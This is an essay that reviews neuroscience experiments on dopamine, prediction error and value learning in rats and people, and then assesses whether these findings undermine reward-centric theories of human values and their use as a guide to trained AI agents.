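| 1, many trials | tone, then light | close to 0 | close to 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, many trials | light, then food | none | close to 0.9 | close to 1 | close to 0.9 |

The ordinary reward prediction error is zero throughout the first stage, but the error in predicting the light starts large and shrinks as the tone comes to predict the light. When the light is later paired with reward, the tone's value rises even though the tone is not presented again.

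Russek and colleagues do not think dopamine carries this error. They suggest that connections might instead strengthen between neurons that are active in succession, with dopamine training only the link from predicted events to reward. *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error* (Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman, 2018) makes the bolder proposal that reward errors are a special case of errors in predicting the features of events. Langdon (2018) also argues that dopamine errors reflect more than reward value. In *What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?*, Akam and Walton compare the idea that dopamine updates a successor representation with the more conservative idea that ordinary reward errors and surprise signals together explain the results.

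The successor representation is less flexible than a full world model. Suppose a rat that relies on it has learned a route through a maze, and an experimenter then puts a barrier near the end. If the rat is placed beside the barrier, it updates only its predictions from that spot. Its predictions from the start still include the blocked path, so on its next run it heads for the barrier. Russek and colleagues cite early evidence that real animals can take the detour at once. The stored predictions also depend on how the animal used to behave, so they may mislead it when a new reward calls for a different route.

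The preconditioning example has a further problem because it treats food as a property of the light. If an experimenter makes the food unattractive without presenting the light, w(light) stays at 1 and the tone keeps its value in the model, whereas real rats lose interest in the tone. Treating food as a separate event would fix this, but M(tone, food) would then stay at zero because the rat never experienced the tone and the food in sequence. The basic successor representation can therefore explain either preconditioning or its sensitivity to devaluation, but not both.

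In another version that Russek and colleagues describe, the learner avoids the problem by storing only which state comes next and linking the steps together when it has to decide. From "light follows tone" and "food follows light", it calculates M(tone, food) as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It can also work out that a barrier blocks the whole route. In a third version, the learner updates its stored predictions by replaying past experiences between trials.

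The dopamine recordings also pose problems for the successor representation. After training, the tone also predicts the siren, so the sum of the errors at the tone should grow from 0.9 to about 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71. The rats' dopamine response to the tone shrank instead, which counts against a successor error unless a decline in novelty outweighed the growth. When white noise replaces the expected siren, the errors are 0.9 for the noise and −0.9 for the siren, which cancel. Total dopamine rose, which a successor error can explain only if dopamine bursts are larger than dips.

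Some evidence also counts against general errors in dopamine pathways. The review *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* describes an experiment in which monkeys usually received one or three drops of juice and only rarely two. Two drops matched the average, so they were surprising without being better or worse than expected. The researchers found a signal for this neutral surprise in the prefrontal cortex but not in the striatum or the ventral tegmental area. This does not rule out a weaker signal, or one that rats have and monkeys lack, but a fully general error should have appeared in those two regions as well.

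### A few neurons and very many targets

A teaching signal made up of many separate errors has to deliver each one to the right connections. A learner that distinguishes 1,000 events needs a million predictions, one for each pair of events, and every transition produces 1,000 errors. A rat has only tens of thousands of dopamine neurons, and each sends branching fibres to many other cells. Neighbouring connections that need different corrections may therefore receive much the same dopamine signal. Reward prediction error avoids this problem because it is a single number that every connection can use.

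Describing events by shared features would reduce the problem, since "loud" or "sweet" applies to many events. The flavour experiment also suggests that the activity of even a small group of dopamine neurons can differ depending on what was surprising. But telling two flavours apart is much easier than correcting 1,000 predictions, and a statistical classifier can use information that the receiving neurons may not be able to use.

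Alternatively, dopamine may control how much is learned, while activity elsewhere determines what is learned. Suppose the connection from "tone" to "siren" strengthens in proportion to the amount of dopamine, but only if neurons for both sounds have just been active. A single burst could then reach the whole region and change only the relevant connection. This fits the stimulation experiments well, because blue light activated dopamine neurons without regard to any natural pattern of activity, yet rats learned specifically that the clicks led to the siren.

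Stalnaker and colleagues acknowledge that this result is hard to explain if the signal is detailed. They suggest that the dopamine neurons still received input about the siren, even though the rat expected it, and that the artificial stimulation may have brought out the pattern that an unexpected siren would have caused. No experiment has yet shown this.

A signal without content cannot fully direct learning when an expectation fails. If noise replaces the siren, the tone's connection to the noise should grow and its connection to the siren should weaken. A single burst cannot specify both changes, so the receiving region must compute which prediction was wrong. That region would then already have the detailed error, and dopamine would only adjust the speed of learning. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024)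 reports that dopamine release in the accumbens did not vary with how fast rats were learning about rewards. This is some evidence against dopamine adjusting the speed of learning, though learning about neutral sounds may work differently.

At present, a general surprise signal whose content is determined elsewhere explains the neutral-sound experiments with the fewest assumptions. The flavour results show that dopamine neurons carry more information than such a signal needs, but they don't show that the brain uses the extra information.

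### Looking backwards from a reward

Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed that an animal that receives a reward looks back to see what came before it. If an odour precedes rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal infers that the odour may cause them. In this theory, called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), dopamine signals that an event is meaningful and that its cause is worth learning. Namboodiri rejects the assumption that animals learn mainly by predicting forwards.

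Qian and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test this theory. Suppose a mouse receives 100 rewards, all after odour A, and then 100 more without odour A. Only half the rewards now follow odour A, whether or not another odour signals the extra ones. If mice learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it, the link between odour A and reward should weaken in both cases, but it weakened only in the mice whose extra rewards were unsignalled. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat two odours that precede the same reward as similar. Every signalled reward would then still follow an odour of the same general kind, which would protect the original association.

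Other evidence favours ANCCR over the simplest temporal-difference models, in which the response to a cue and the dip at a missing reward develop together. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), the response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials with a missing reward, and the dip emerged after about 107. According to the paper, a temporal-difference model could still explain the delay if animals learn a reward's timing only after learning that the cue predicts it. Namboodiri told Mesa that Campbell and colleagues' circuit does not completely rule out ANCCR.

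The theory requires an event to be meaningful, but not necessarily a reward. To explain learning about neutral sounds, it would have to treat a siren as meaningful before the siren had led to food.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

An experimenter could record many individual dopamine neurons in the same rats when two familiar neutral sounds are unexpectedly swapped, and when two equally liked flavours are. If the neurons signal a single reward error, they should respond to neither swap. If they signal several reward errors, they should respond only to the flavour swap, and if they signal a general error, they should respond to both. The rats would need enough earlier experience of the sounds to remove any value from novelty, but too much would slow their learning about the sounds.

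Recordings alone could not show whether the brain uses the content of the signal. That would require identifying the dopamine neurons that respond most to unexpected white noise and activating only those neurons while a rat hears a tone followed by a fully expected siren. Some rats would then learn that the siren means food, and others would learn that the noise means food. If the pattern of activity specifies what to learn, the rats that learned about the noise should go to the food port when they hear the tone, even though noise never followed it. If dopamine only controls how much to learn, the stimulation should instead increase visits by the rats that learned about the siren. The test should take place without stimulation, which could drive the visits directly.

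The stimulation experiments so far have not been this selective. Individual cells are much harder to target in the ventral tegmental area, which is deep in the brain, than near the surface of the cortex.

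## How knowledge about the world changes what is wanted

A rat may learn that a tone leads to a light, but it has no reason to care about the tone while the light leads to nothing. If the rat later learns that the light predicts food, it may go to the food port when it hears the tone, because it already knows that the tone leads to the light.

### Calculating what a cue is worth

A learner with a world model doesn't need to store how good a cue is. When the cue appears, it can multiply the probability of each outcome by what that outcome is worth at the moment, and add up the results:

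worth of cue = P(outcome 1 | cue) × u(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2 | cue) × u(outcome 2) + …

P(outcome | cue) is the probability that the outcome follows the cue, and u is the outcome's current worth to the animal, which can be negative. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) gives a longer version that covers many future steps and makes u depend on the animal's bodily state.

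Suppose a light follows a tone 90 per cent of the time. In later training without the tone, a sugar pellet follows the light on 70 per cent of trials and a drop of juice on another 20 per cent. A pellet is worth 1 to the rat and juice 0.5, and delays don't matter. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after a meal of pellets, without presenting the tone or the light, so a pellet is now worth −0.5.

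| Stage | Inferred worth of light | Inferred worth of tone | Cached value of light | Cached value of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After tone–light training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After light–food training | 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | close to 0.8 | 0 |
| After the illness | 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.9 × (−0.25) = −0.225 | close to 0.8 | 0 |

The illness did not change any of the probabilities, but the inferred value of both cues fell below zero. Real rats also lose interest in a preconditioned cue after the food has made them ill.

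In the experiments with neutral sounds, dopamine seems to have raised one of these probabilities. After the food training, the tone would be worth only 0.16 to a rat that had learned the tone–light pairing poorly and put its probability at 0.2, compared with 0.72 to a rat that had learned it well. A teaching signal with no information about reward can therefore greatly change what an animal later wants. But it can't produce a desire by itself, because cues are worth nothing if every outcome is worth nothing, whatever the probabilities.

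### A lever that predicted salt

An outcome can also gain appeal without any new experience of it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. When one lever appeared, a tube squirted salt water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

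The experimenters then injected a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic a lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Most of the rats also made the mouth movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

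A cached value can't explain the rats' sudden approach to the lever. Every earlier appearance of the lever had been followed by a salty taste they disliked, so its cached value would have stayed negative until they tasted salt again and liked it. An inferred value can change at once, because the rats still expect saltiness and only the value of saltiness has changed.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) instead keeps the stored value and adjusts it for the state of the body. One version of the model adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa) to the learned reward. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned reward of −1 stays at −1. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 10, the lever's value rises to −1 + 2.3 = 1.3. But the brain must apply this correction to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever.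 Berridge, who helped create the model, later pointed out with Dayan that the brain can do this only if it knows which lever predicts salt, which already amounts to a simple world model.

In the lever experiment, a rat may need only a link between the lever and a salty taste, together with inherited circuits that make the taste attractive when sodium is low. The experiment does not require the rat to imagine a future and plan for it. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment from 1982 in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to learned cues for salt when they lacked sodium. In some other experiments, rats that lacked sodium did not choose an action that had earlier produced salt until they had tasted salt in their new state. One possible reason is that a rat is at first very uncertain how much the salt is now worth, so it follows older habits.

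Dopamine's role in this change is unclear. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that accumulates in recently active neurons. The lever and the lack of sodium together raised Fos in the ventral tegmental area, but Fos does not show whether dopamine neurons fired in bursts. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt differently depending on an animal's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the animal's appetite for salt.

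### Dopamine neurons and inferred worth

*Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) provides more direct evidence that dopamine neurons receive information about inferred worth. The researchers recorded from the ventral tegmental area of 14 rats during sensory preconditioning. In one version, the rats heard clicks followed by a tone, and white noise followed by a siren, 12 times each. They then received flavoured milk with the tone but not with the siren.

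In the final test, the researchers identified 52 probable dopamine neurons by their firing patterns. These neurons fired more in the first second of the clicks than in the first second of the noise, although neither sound had ever preceded milk. Neurons whose responses to the tone and the siren differed more also tended to respond more differently to the clicks and the noise (correlation 0.63). The same neurons therefore seem to combine cached and inferred information in one signal.

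*Prediction Error* (Doll and Daw, 2016), a commentary on the experiment, describes three ways this could happen. During the test, the clicks might remind the rat of the tone, leading it to infer that milk is coming. Alternatively, the tone might have reminded the rat of the clicks during the milk training, or the rat's brain might have replayed both kinds of training between sessions. In the last two cases, the clicks would already have a cached value before the test, and the neurons could be signalling an ordinary reward prediction error.

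Sadacca and colleagues designed the training to make reminders during the milk stage unlikely. The clicks always came before the tone, and animals learn little from that order about what precedes a cue. The rats also heard the tone with milk about three times as often as they had heard it after the clicks, which should have weakened any reminder. In an earlier experiment with the same procedure, switching off the orbitofrontal cortex during the test abolished the response to the preconditioned cue but not to the food-paired cue. This result suggests the rats were making an inference during the test. It also counts against replay, though the evidence comes from different rats, and Costa and colleagues later found no such difference in dopamine release.

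Even if the neurons do signal inferred worth, the animal may not learn about the world from that signal. Sadacca and colleagues note that a dopamine signal could draw on a world model and still train only cached values.

### How inferred worth could train cached values

Priestley and Akam (2026) build a model on that possibility in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*. The model is meant to explain why dopamine often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward in a familiar place, where ordinary temporal-difference errors should be close to zero.

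In their model, the animal has a cached value V_TD for each place and can also infer a value V_MB from its knowledge of the route. The prediction error uses both:

δ = r + γ[kV_MB(s′) + (1 − k)V_TD(s′)] − V_TD(s)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much the inferred value counts. It affects only the new estimate, to the left of the minus sign. The old prediction, on the right, is the cached value alone because that is the value being corrected.

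Suppose a rat knows the way to food but all its cached values are still zero. With γ = 0.9, places three, two and one steps from the food have inferred values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If k = 0.5, the errors on reaching these places are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45, so dopamine rises as the rat approaches. Each error also raises the cached value of the place the rat just left. Once the cached values match the inferred ones, the error on moving from the first place to the second is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and dopamine no longer rises during the approach.

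In simulations, cached values became accurate sooner in this model than in ordinary temporal-difference learning, but learning was slower than in the ordinary version when Priestley and Akam used inferred values for both value terms of the prediction error. The model also reproduces the results of two experiments. In one, dopamine ramps appeared within a few runs in a new environment and shrank over long training. In the other, a reward at one location changed the next ramp towards it, even when the rat came by a different route.

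If the model is right, knowledge acquired without reward could affect behaviour long after the animal stopped consulting it. A rat might explore a maze with no food in it, later find food there, infer which paths lead to it, and store the results as cached values. Dopamine would let the world model influence a system that keeps no record of outcomes.

All three reviewers for the journal *eLife* liked the idea, and one found the match with recent experiments compelling. The other two questioned how much the model adds. Existing models explain several of the same findings, and using the inferred values alone might explain most of them. Priestley and Akam keep k at 0.5 throughout and usually make the inferred system learn 50 times faster than the cached one. In one simulation they lower the faster rate without giving a reason. Evidence is mixed on whether real ramps fade, as the model predicts.

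Another objection concerns the circuit that Campbell and colleagues described, in which the new estimate and the old prediction come from the same striatal cells. One reviewer argued that if the frontal cortex added inferred value only to the new estimate, the extra input would act as a constant bias and push cached values too high. The reviewer didn't think this was necessarily fatal, but a model meant to explain efficient learning has to address it.

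### Means and ends

Suppose a woman studies Italian because her company has offered her a post in Milan, and then the office there closes. If she loses interest in Italian, she wanted it as a means. If she keeps studying although it no longer leads to anything else she wants, she probably values it for itself.

In the notation for inferred worth, anything X that an agent can pursue has two sources of worth:

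total worth of X = u(X) + P(outcome 1 | X) × u(outcome 1) + …

u(X) is above zero if X is an end and zero if X is purely a means, in which case all of X's worth comes from what it leads to. Learning about the world changes the probabilities, which can make Italian more or less useful, but under the formula this usefulness never changes u(X). An agent that followed the formula exactly would therefore never come to value a means for its own sake.

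In the preconditioning experiments, the rats wanted food, and the tone only signaled that food might be coming. They may not have wanted the tone even as a means of getting food, since rats would not press a lever to hear such a cue.

The salt lever is harder to classify as a means or an end. Gnawing it brought the rats no salt, so they weren't using it as a means in the ordinary sense. But it wasn't an end in itself either, because its appeal depended on how much they needed salt. The lever seems to have become attractive because it predicted the taste of salt. The taste is a better candidate for an end. Sodium keeps rats alive, but there is no sign that they seek salt because they know this. Their new appetite for salt also didn't come from past reward, because until then they had always found intense saltiness disgusting.

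The recordings by Sadacca and colleagues can't show whether a neuron that fires for the clicks is responding to them as a sign of milk or as something the rat likes in its own right. The correlation suggests that the signal is much the same for direct and inferred predictions.

In Priestley and Akam's model, a means can stay attractive for a while after its purpose has gone. If the food at the end of a path becomes worthless, the inferred value of the last place drops to 0 but its cached value is still 1, so the combined estimate is 0.5 and the rat may keep approaching. Each fruitless visit then lowers the cached value until none is left. Persistence after devaluation is therefore weak evidence that a means has become an end.

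Dayan and Berridge suggest another reason for caution, which is that after long training a cue may call to mind only "something tasty" and no longer a particular food. An animal with this vague expectation would keep responding after the experimenter spoiled one food, because other tasty things would still be worth having. Similarly, the woman might keep up her Italian because she vaguely expects it to be useful somewhere.

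To show that a means had become an end, an experimenter would have to rule out all of these explanations, as well as habit. Suppose a sound has preceded food for months. The experimenter makes every similar food unattractive, then plays the sound without food until any cached value should have faded. The rats then get a new lever that produces only the sound. If they learn to press it and keep pressing it more than rats that have heard the sound equally often but never before food, they have probably come to value the sound for itself. An old habit can't explain the pressing because the lever is new. Conditioned reinforcement experiments come closest to this test. In them, rats work for a food-paired cue even after the food has lost its appeal, but that could still reflect a cached value that had not yet faded.

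### Where the worth of outcomes comes from

The formula for inferred worth treats u as given. In a video game, the program gives the player points, but an animal eating an apple in a forest gets only the taste, with no score for how good the apple is. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the reward paradox, because the animal has to work out for itself what counts as a reward.

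In the theory of bodily need that Juechems and Summerfield adopt, the brain compares the body's present state with a desired state, or setpoint, and whatever reduces the distance between them is rewarding. Suppose that a rat is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If these shortages are treated as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, the rat's distance from the setpoint is the hypotenuse, √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of water reduces this distance to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of 0.53. If the rat were not short of water, drinking more would bring no reward.

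*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same idea to salt, so that the reward from its taste depends on how far the body's sodium is from its setpoint. But need can't fully explain reward, because animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which doesn't nourish them.

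Innate circuits could explain both facts, if evolution made sweetness pleasant because sweet things are usually nutritious. These circuits also have to connect each need to the right sensation. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes how warmth becomes more pleasant when an animal is cold, and seawater becomes rewarding when the animal lacks sodium. Without an inherited link between the need for sodium and saltiness, a rat that lacked sodium would have to taste salt to discover that it helped. The results with rats that had no neocortex suggest that this link lies at least partly in older structures beneath the neocortex.

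Neither explanation easily covers wanting to climb a mountain or become a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people create new setpoints for things like professional status or moral worth, and that progress towards them is rewarding in the same way as drinking when thirsty. In their example, a student decides to become a lawyer, and studying for exams becomes attractive because it brings her closer to that goal.

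They support this with a brain-scanning experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance between the two, regardless of the total number of animals. But participants' pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so balancing the zoo was how they earned money. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone valued balance for itself.

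The proposal also risks being circular. If reward is progress towards a goal, reward can't explain why the student chose that goal. Juechems and Summerfield admit that they do not know how people set their goals. They suggest that simple needs may generate more complicated goals, that friends and advertisers influence the choice, and that some of it may be arbitrary. If the first suggestion is right, a legal career would still be a means to security or company, even if an indirect one. The other two leave more room for a new end, but they don't explain how a friend's suggestion could make a career worth having for its own sake.

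## The argument from dopamine to human values, premise by premise

If dopamine teaches animals about lights and sirens as well as food, it is tempting to conclude that reward cannot be the source of what people care about. The argument has six steps:

1. Reward-centric theories hold that a person's values are products of a scalar reinforcement signal, a single number that strengthens or weakens whatever came before it.
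2. In humans, that signal is dopamine.
3. Dopamine also teaches associations that carry no learned value.
4. So the history of the signal is not a history of reward.
5. So human values are not products of scalar reward.
6. So the way humans form values is a poor guide to agents trained on scalar reward.

The experiments with neutral sounds support step 3. The rest depends on what dopamine is, what the theories claim, and whether each conclusion follows.

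### Reward and the signal that carries it

Step 2, the claim that the signal is dopamine, has a good deal of support in standard neuroscience. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex. But the review also describes reward signals in particular neurons of the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex that project only to selected groups of cells, so dopamine isn't the only candidate even on the standard account.

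A bigger problem is that "signal" means different things in the first two steps. In the theories, reward forms values, but dopamine is at most the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Suppose a man drinks an equally good coffee on 100 mornings. Each coffee gives a reward of 1, he expects nothing at first, and his learning rate is 0.5. His errors are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Over the 100 mornings, the rewards add up to 100 and the errors to about 2.

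Even if dopamine signalled only reward prediction errors, its history would differ from the history of reward, and nobody treats that difference as an objection to reward-centric theories. Step 4 therefore counts against those theories only if it means that part of the dopamine signal's history does not derive from reward at all.

A theorist can also reject step 2 by locating reward in innate circuits upstream of dopamine. In the comments under his post *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies* (last revised in December 2024), Byrnes imagines needing salt and biting into a peanut that turns out to be salty. The taste buds connect directly to the brainstem, so its innate circuits detect the salt regardless of what the rest of the brain expected, and a dopamine burst follows. On this view, those circuits make the salt rewarding, and dopamine only passes on the result. Salt is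 therefore just as rewarding even if dopamine also carries information about sirens.

Anyone who makes this reply has to identify the innate circuits without relying on dopamine, because otherwise they could attribute any dopamine burst to an undiscovered reward. Identifying the circuits independently can be done for salt, but nobody has done it for a value like justice.

A theorist might also object to the word "scalar" in step 1. The writer of the Asterisk essay has proposed since 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised cost functions (rules for scoring how badly a system is doing), which might train different parts of the cortex. Such a theory could still trace values to innate training signals without reducing those signals to one number.

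### Could dopamine supply enough detail?

In his post, Byrnes proposes that some dopamine signals in mammals correct particular circuits, such as the one that controls salivation. If a person's mouth suddenly fills with salt, the brainstem can send a dopamine signal indicating that the circuit should already have been producing saliva. Each signal corrects one output, so 47 outputs need 47 signals. Byrnes admits that his case for this in mammals is indirect, though he thinks the evidence in fruit flies is very clear.

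A commenter, surprised by the 2017 experiments, asked whether dopamine might also help the brain learn to predict its own sensory input. In those experiments, stimulating dopamine neurons restored blocked learning of associations between neutral events, and silencing the neurons weakened such learning.

Byrnes was doubtful, replying that sensory areas can learn from their own errors without dopamine. If dopamine supplied the corrections, the brain would need at least one dopamine neuron for every dimension of what it predicts. Animals predict in terms of a very large number of objects and concepts, which change as the animal learns, but the number of dopamine neurons seems fixed.

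The commenter agreed that dopamine could not supply that much detail, but suggested it might only allow the model to change. In the silencing experiment, the rats' neurons presumably still registered that a sound was unexpected, yet the rats learned less. But the commenter couldn't see why the brain would need dopamine as an intermediary if the cortex already had the error.

Byrnes answered with an example in which he is idly watching traffic from his porch and sees a red car followed by a green one. The green car is unexpected, but it isn't a prediction error, because he had made no prediction about its colour. Whether to make a prediction is a decision, and Byrnes thinks that if the brain learns to make such decisions, it must learn from reward. He guessed that the stimulated rats had learned to attend to the redundant cue, or to combine it with the cue they already knew.

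The small number of dopamine neurons is a good argument against the idea that dopamine specifies everything an animal learns, but it doesn't refute step 3, which requires only that dopamine cause the learning. Evidence about the signal's detail is mixed. Stalnaker and colleagues could identify a surprising flavour from the activity of 30 dopamine neurons within 175 milliseconds of its delivery, but they could not tell whether the pattern represented the new flavour or the absence of the old one. *Sensory prediction errors in the human midbrain signal identity violations independent of perceptual distance* (Suarez, Howard and colleagues, 2019) found that the midbrain's response to an unexpected reward did not depend on how much it differed from the expected one. A signal that corrected predictions in detail would probably need to distinguish the new reward from the missing one and convey how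 much they differed.

Byrnes's point about attention is a more serious challenge, because it would mean that the supposedly reward-free learning came from reward learning. But it does not easily explain the later recordings by Costa and colleagues, in which natural dopamine release rose when two familiar neutral sounds swapped places. Nothing had rewarded the rats for attending to those sounds. Byrnes could add an innate reward for surprising events, which is plausible for a curious animal, but then the disagreement would be partly about whether to call surprise a reward.

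An experimenter could test the idea by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats learn that clicks lead to a siren, then pairing the clicks with something new, such as a floor vibration, without stimulation. The rats should learn about the vibration unusually quickly if they have learned to attend to the clicks, but not if the stimulation only strengthened the link between the clicks and the siren.

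### From rats to people

Nobody has repeated the stimulation and silencing experiments in people, which would require putting a virus and an optic fibre into a healthy person's midbrain. The human evidence comes from brain scans, such as those by Howard and Kahnt, in which the midbrain responded when one food odour replaced another that people liked just as much.

*Midbrain signaling of identity prediction errors depends on orbitofrontal cortex networks* (2024) links the midbrain's response to such changes with the orbitofrontal cortex, which rats need in order to infer food from a preconditioned cue. This suggests that people and rats use similar circuits, but every unexpected event in these experiments was a reward. The scans therefore can't show that human dopamine responds to neutral events, let alone that it teaches people about them.

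A drug study might come closer. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) gave rats a drug that blocks either D1 or D2 receptors before pairing two neutral cues. They then paired one of the cues with a mild electric shock. Rats that had received either drug later showed less fear of the other cue. This is useful support from a separate laboratory, and the result doesn't depend on an expectation of food because the task used shock. But a drug that blocked both types of receptor had no effect, which is puzzling, and drugs act for much longer than a dopamine burst lasts.

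Researchers could test step 3 by giving people a dopamine-blocking drug before they learn which neutral pictures go together. If people on the drug learned as well as usual, the argument would lose much of its support at that step. Dopamine probably plays some part in such learning in people, since the midbrain is so similar in rats and humans. It is unclear how large that part is, because people learn so much from being told.

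### A second job and the first one

Even if step 3 is true of humans, dopamine could teach people about neutral events while reward, acting through dopamine, still formed their values. The step from a mixed history of dopamine (step 4) to values that do not come from reward (step 5) therefore needs a further premise, that the reward-free part of the signal creates values.

The experiments provide little support for this premise. Rats that learned through dopamine stimulation that one sound led to another would not press a lever for the first sound. Sharpe and colleagues add that stimulation at the start of the siren did not seem to make the siren more valuable either, since stimulated rats and controls pressed for it about equally. However, both groups had heard the siren before food 96 times, which could have hidden a small difference. Stronger evidence that this learning leaves a cue with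 no value would give us less reason to think that it produces values.

Step 5 is also ambiguous. It could mean that reward is not the only thing that determines a person's values, or that reward does not determine them at all. The first claim is easy to accept. In shard theory, for example, the same apple juice could teach one baby to pursue juice and another to pursue sweetness, depending on what each had in mind when the reward arrived. But neither baby would have acquired her value without the reward.

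Supporting the stronger claim would require an example of a person who came to care about something for its own sake without any involvement of reward or an innate drive. A neutral dopamine burst doesn't provide such an example.

### People as a guide to trained agents

The conclusion about AI (step 6) depends on the kind of agent. A person who learns a great deal through prediction may be a poor guide to an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns only from a score. But developers also train AI systems on both prediction and reward, and a person who learns in both ways is a better guide to those systems than a person who learns only from reward. Evidence for reward-free learning in the brain could therefore strengthen the comparison between people and these systems.

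Shard theory's reasons for studying people hold even if the brain is not trained purely by reward. The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner also argue that humans are the only known general intelligence to develop values compatible with human ones, so researchers should start by finding out how that happens.

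Some differences are a bigger problem for the comparison than dopamine is. Children grow up among people who can reward and punish them, and they cannot easily overpower or deceive those people. It is unclear whether the kind of feedback that makes children cooperative would also work on an agent much more powerful than the people giving it.

### What each theory would have to change

Step 3 is a bigger problem for the strong form of reward-centric theory, in which reward alone is enough to produce knowledge and values, than for the weak form. The weak form already includes a separate learner for the world model, so it is compatible with some teaching signals involving no reward. The four theories differ in how much they depend on dopamine.

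| Theory | What its defenders can reject | What they must revise or explain |
|---|---|---|
| "Reward is enough" (strong form) | That reward is a dopamine signal (step 2) | Why animals learn about neutral events that have never led to reward |
| Shard theory (weak form) | Step 2, and the stronger reading of step 5 | Whether surprise can create shards |
| Byrnes's account (weak form) | That there is only one signal (step 1), and step 2 | Why silencing dopamine neurons impairs predictive learning |
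| Schroeder's theory of desire | That all dopamine-driven learning bears on values (the move to step 5) | Which dopamine-driven learning is reward learning |

Silver and colleagues allow an agent to use "additional experiential signals" to gain more reward, and a dopamine signal about sirens could be one of these.

However, a rat can learn in 12 pairings that one neutral sound leads to another, without any reward. The paper's defenders can say that evolution gave rats this ability, much as the paper says that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to flee from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. That is reasonable, but it shifts part of the explanation from the rewards an animal receives to the reproductive success of its ancestors, which is not a goal the rat itself is pursuing.

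Pope and Turner leave dopamine out of shard theory, so they can accept the experimental findings without giving up their account of reward. Their account would be harder to defend if the brain did not keep prediction and reward separate. Suppose a door slams while a baby is turning round, and the dopamine burst that follows the noise strengthens turning round, as juice would. The baby then acquires a tendency that no reward produced. Shard theory counts any context-dependent influence on decisions as a value, so Pope and Turner would have to either accept that some values do not come from reward or narrow their definition.

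Byrnes can accommodate the argument more easily, because he already gives dopamine several roles and locates reward upstream of it. He would also still call a system a reinforcement learner if it trained its world model by prediction, so evidence that the brain learns both by reinforcement and by prediction does not count against his view. The argument neither refutes nor supports his claim that innate drives are the source of every desire. He does have to revise his claim that predictive learning in the cortex does not need dopamine. He could do this by adopting his own suggestion about attention or by giving dopamine another role.

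Evidence of value-free dopamine signals is hardest for Schroeder to set aside, because he identifies the learning signal behind human desire with dopamine release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes that learning as "reward-based", and how far the evidence challenges his theory depends heavily on what that term means.

In later work with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Schroeder gives the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles after he makes a good step. If Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal in response, the smile, or what it signifies, is a reward for him. Now suppose the band changes key, and his brain releases dopamine only because he was expecting different notes. If all dopamine-driven learning counted as reward learning, the theory would imply that Juan had wanted the key change.

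Schroeder could define reward learning as only the learning that makes an event worth working for. The rats' refusal to press a lever for the preconditioned sound would then count in his favour. But this definition relies on an animal's willingness to pursue something, and reward learning was supposed to explain what it means to want something. He could instead define reward learning by where it happens in the brain, if neuroscientists found that it and sensory learning take place in different regions or connections.

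*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, by the philosopher Jeremy Pober, identifies desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding, rather than with its response when the thing arrives. Pober argues that the structure of the reward system fits this version of the theory but not the original, and that the difference affects whether addiction makes people less responsible for what they do. The revision doesn't solve the problem of Juan and the band, because Pober still defines a reward as whatever triggers this kind of learning.

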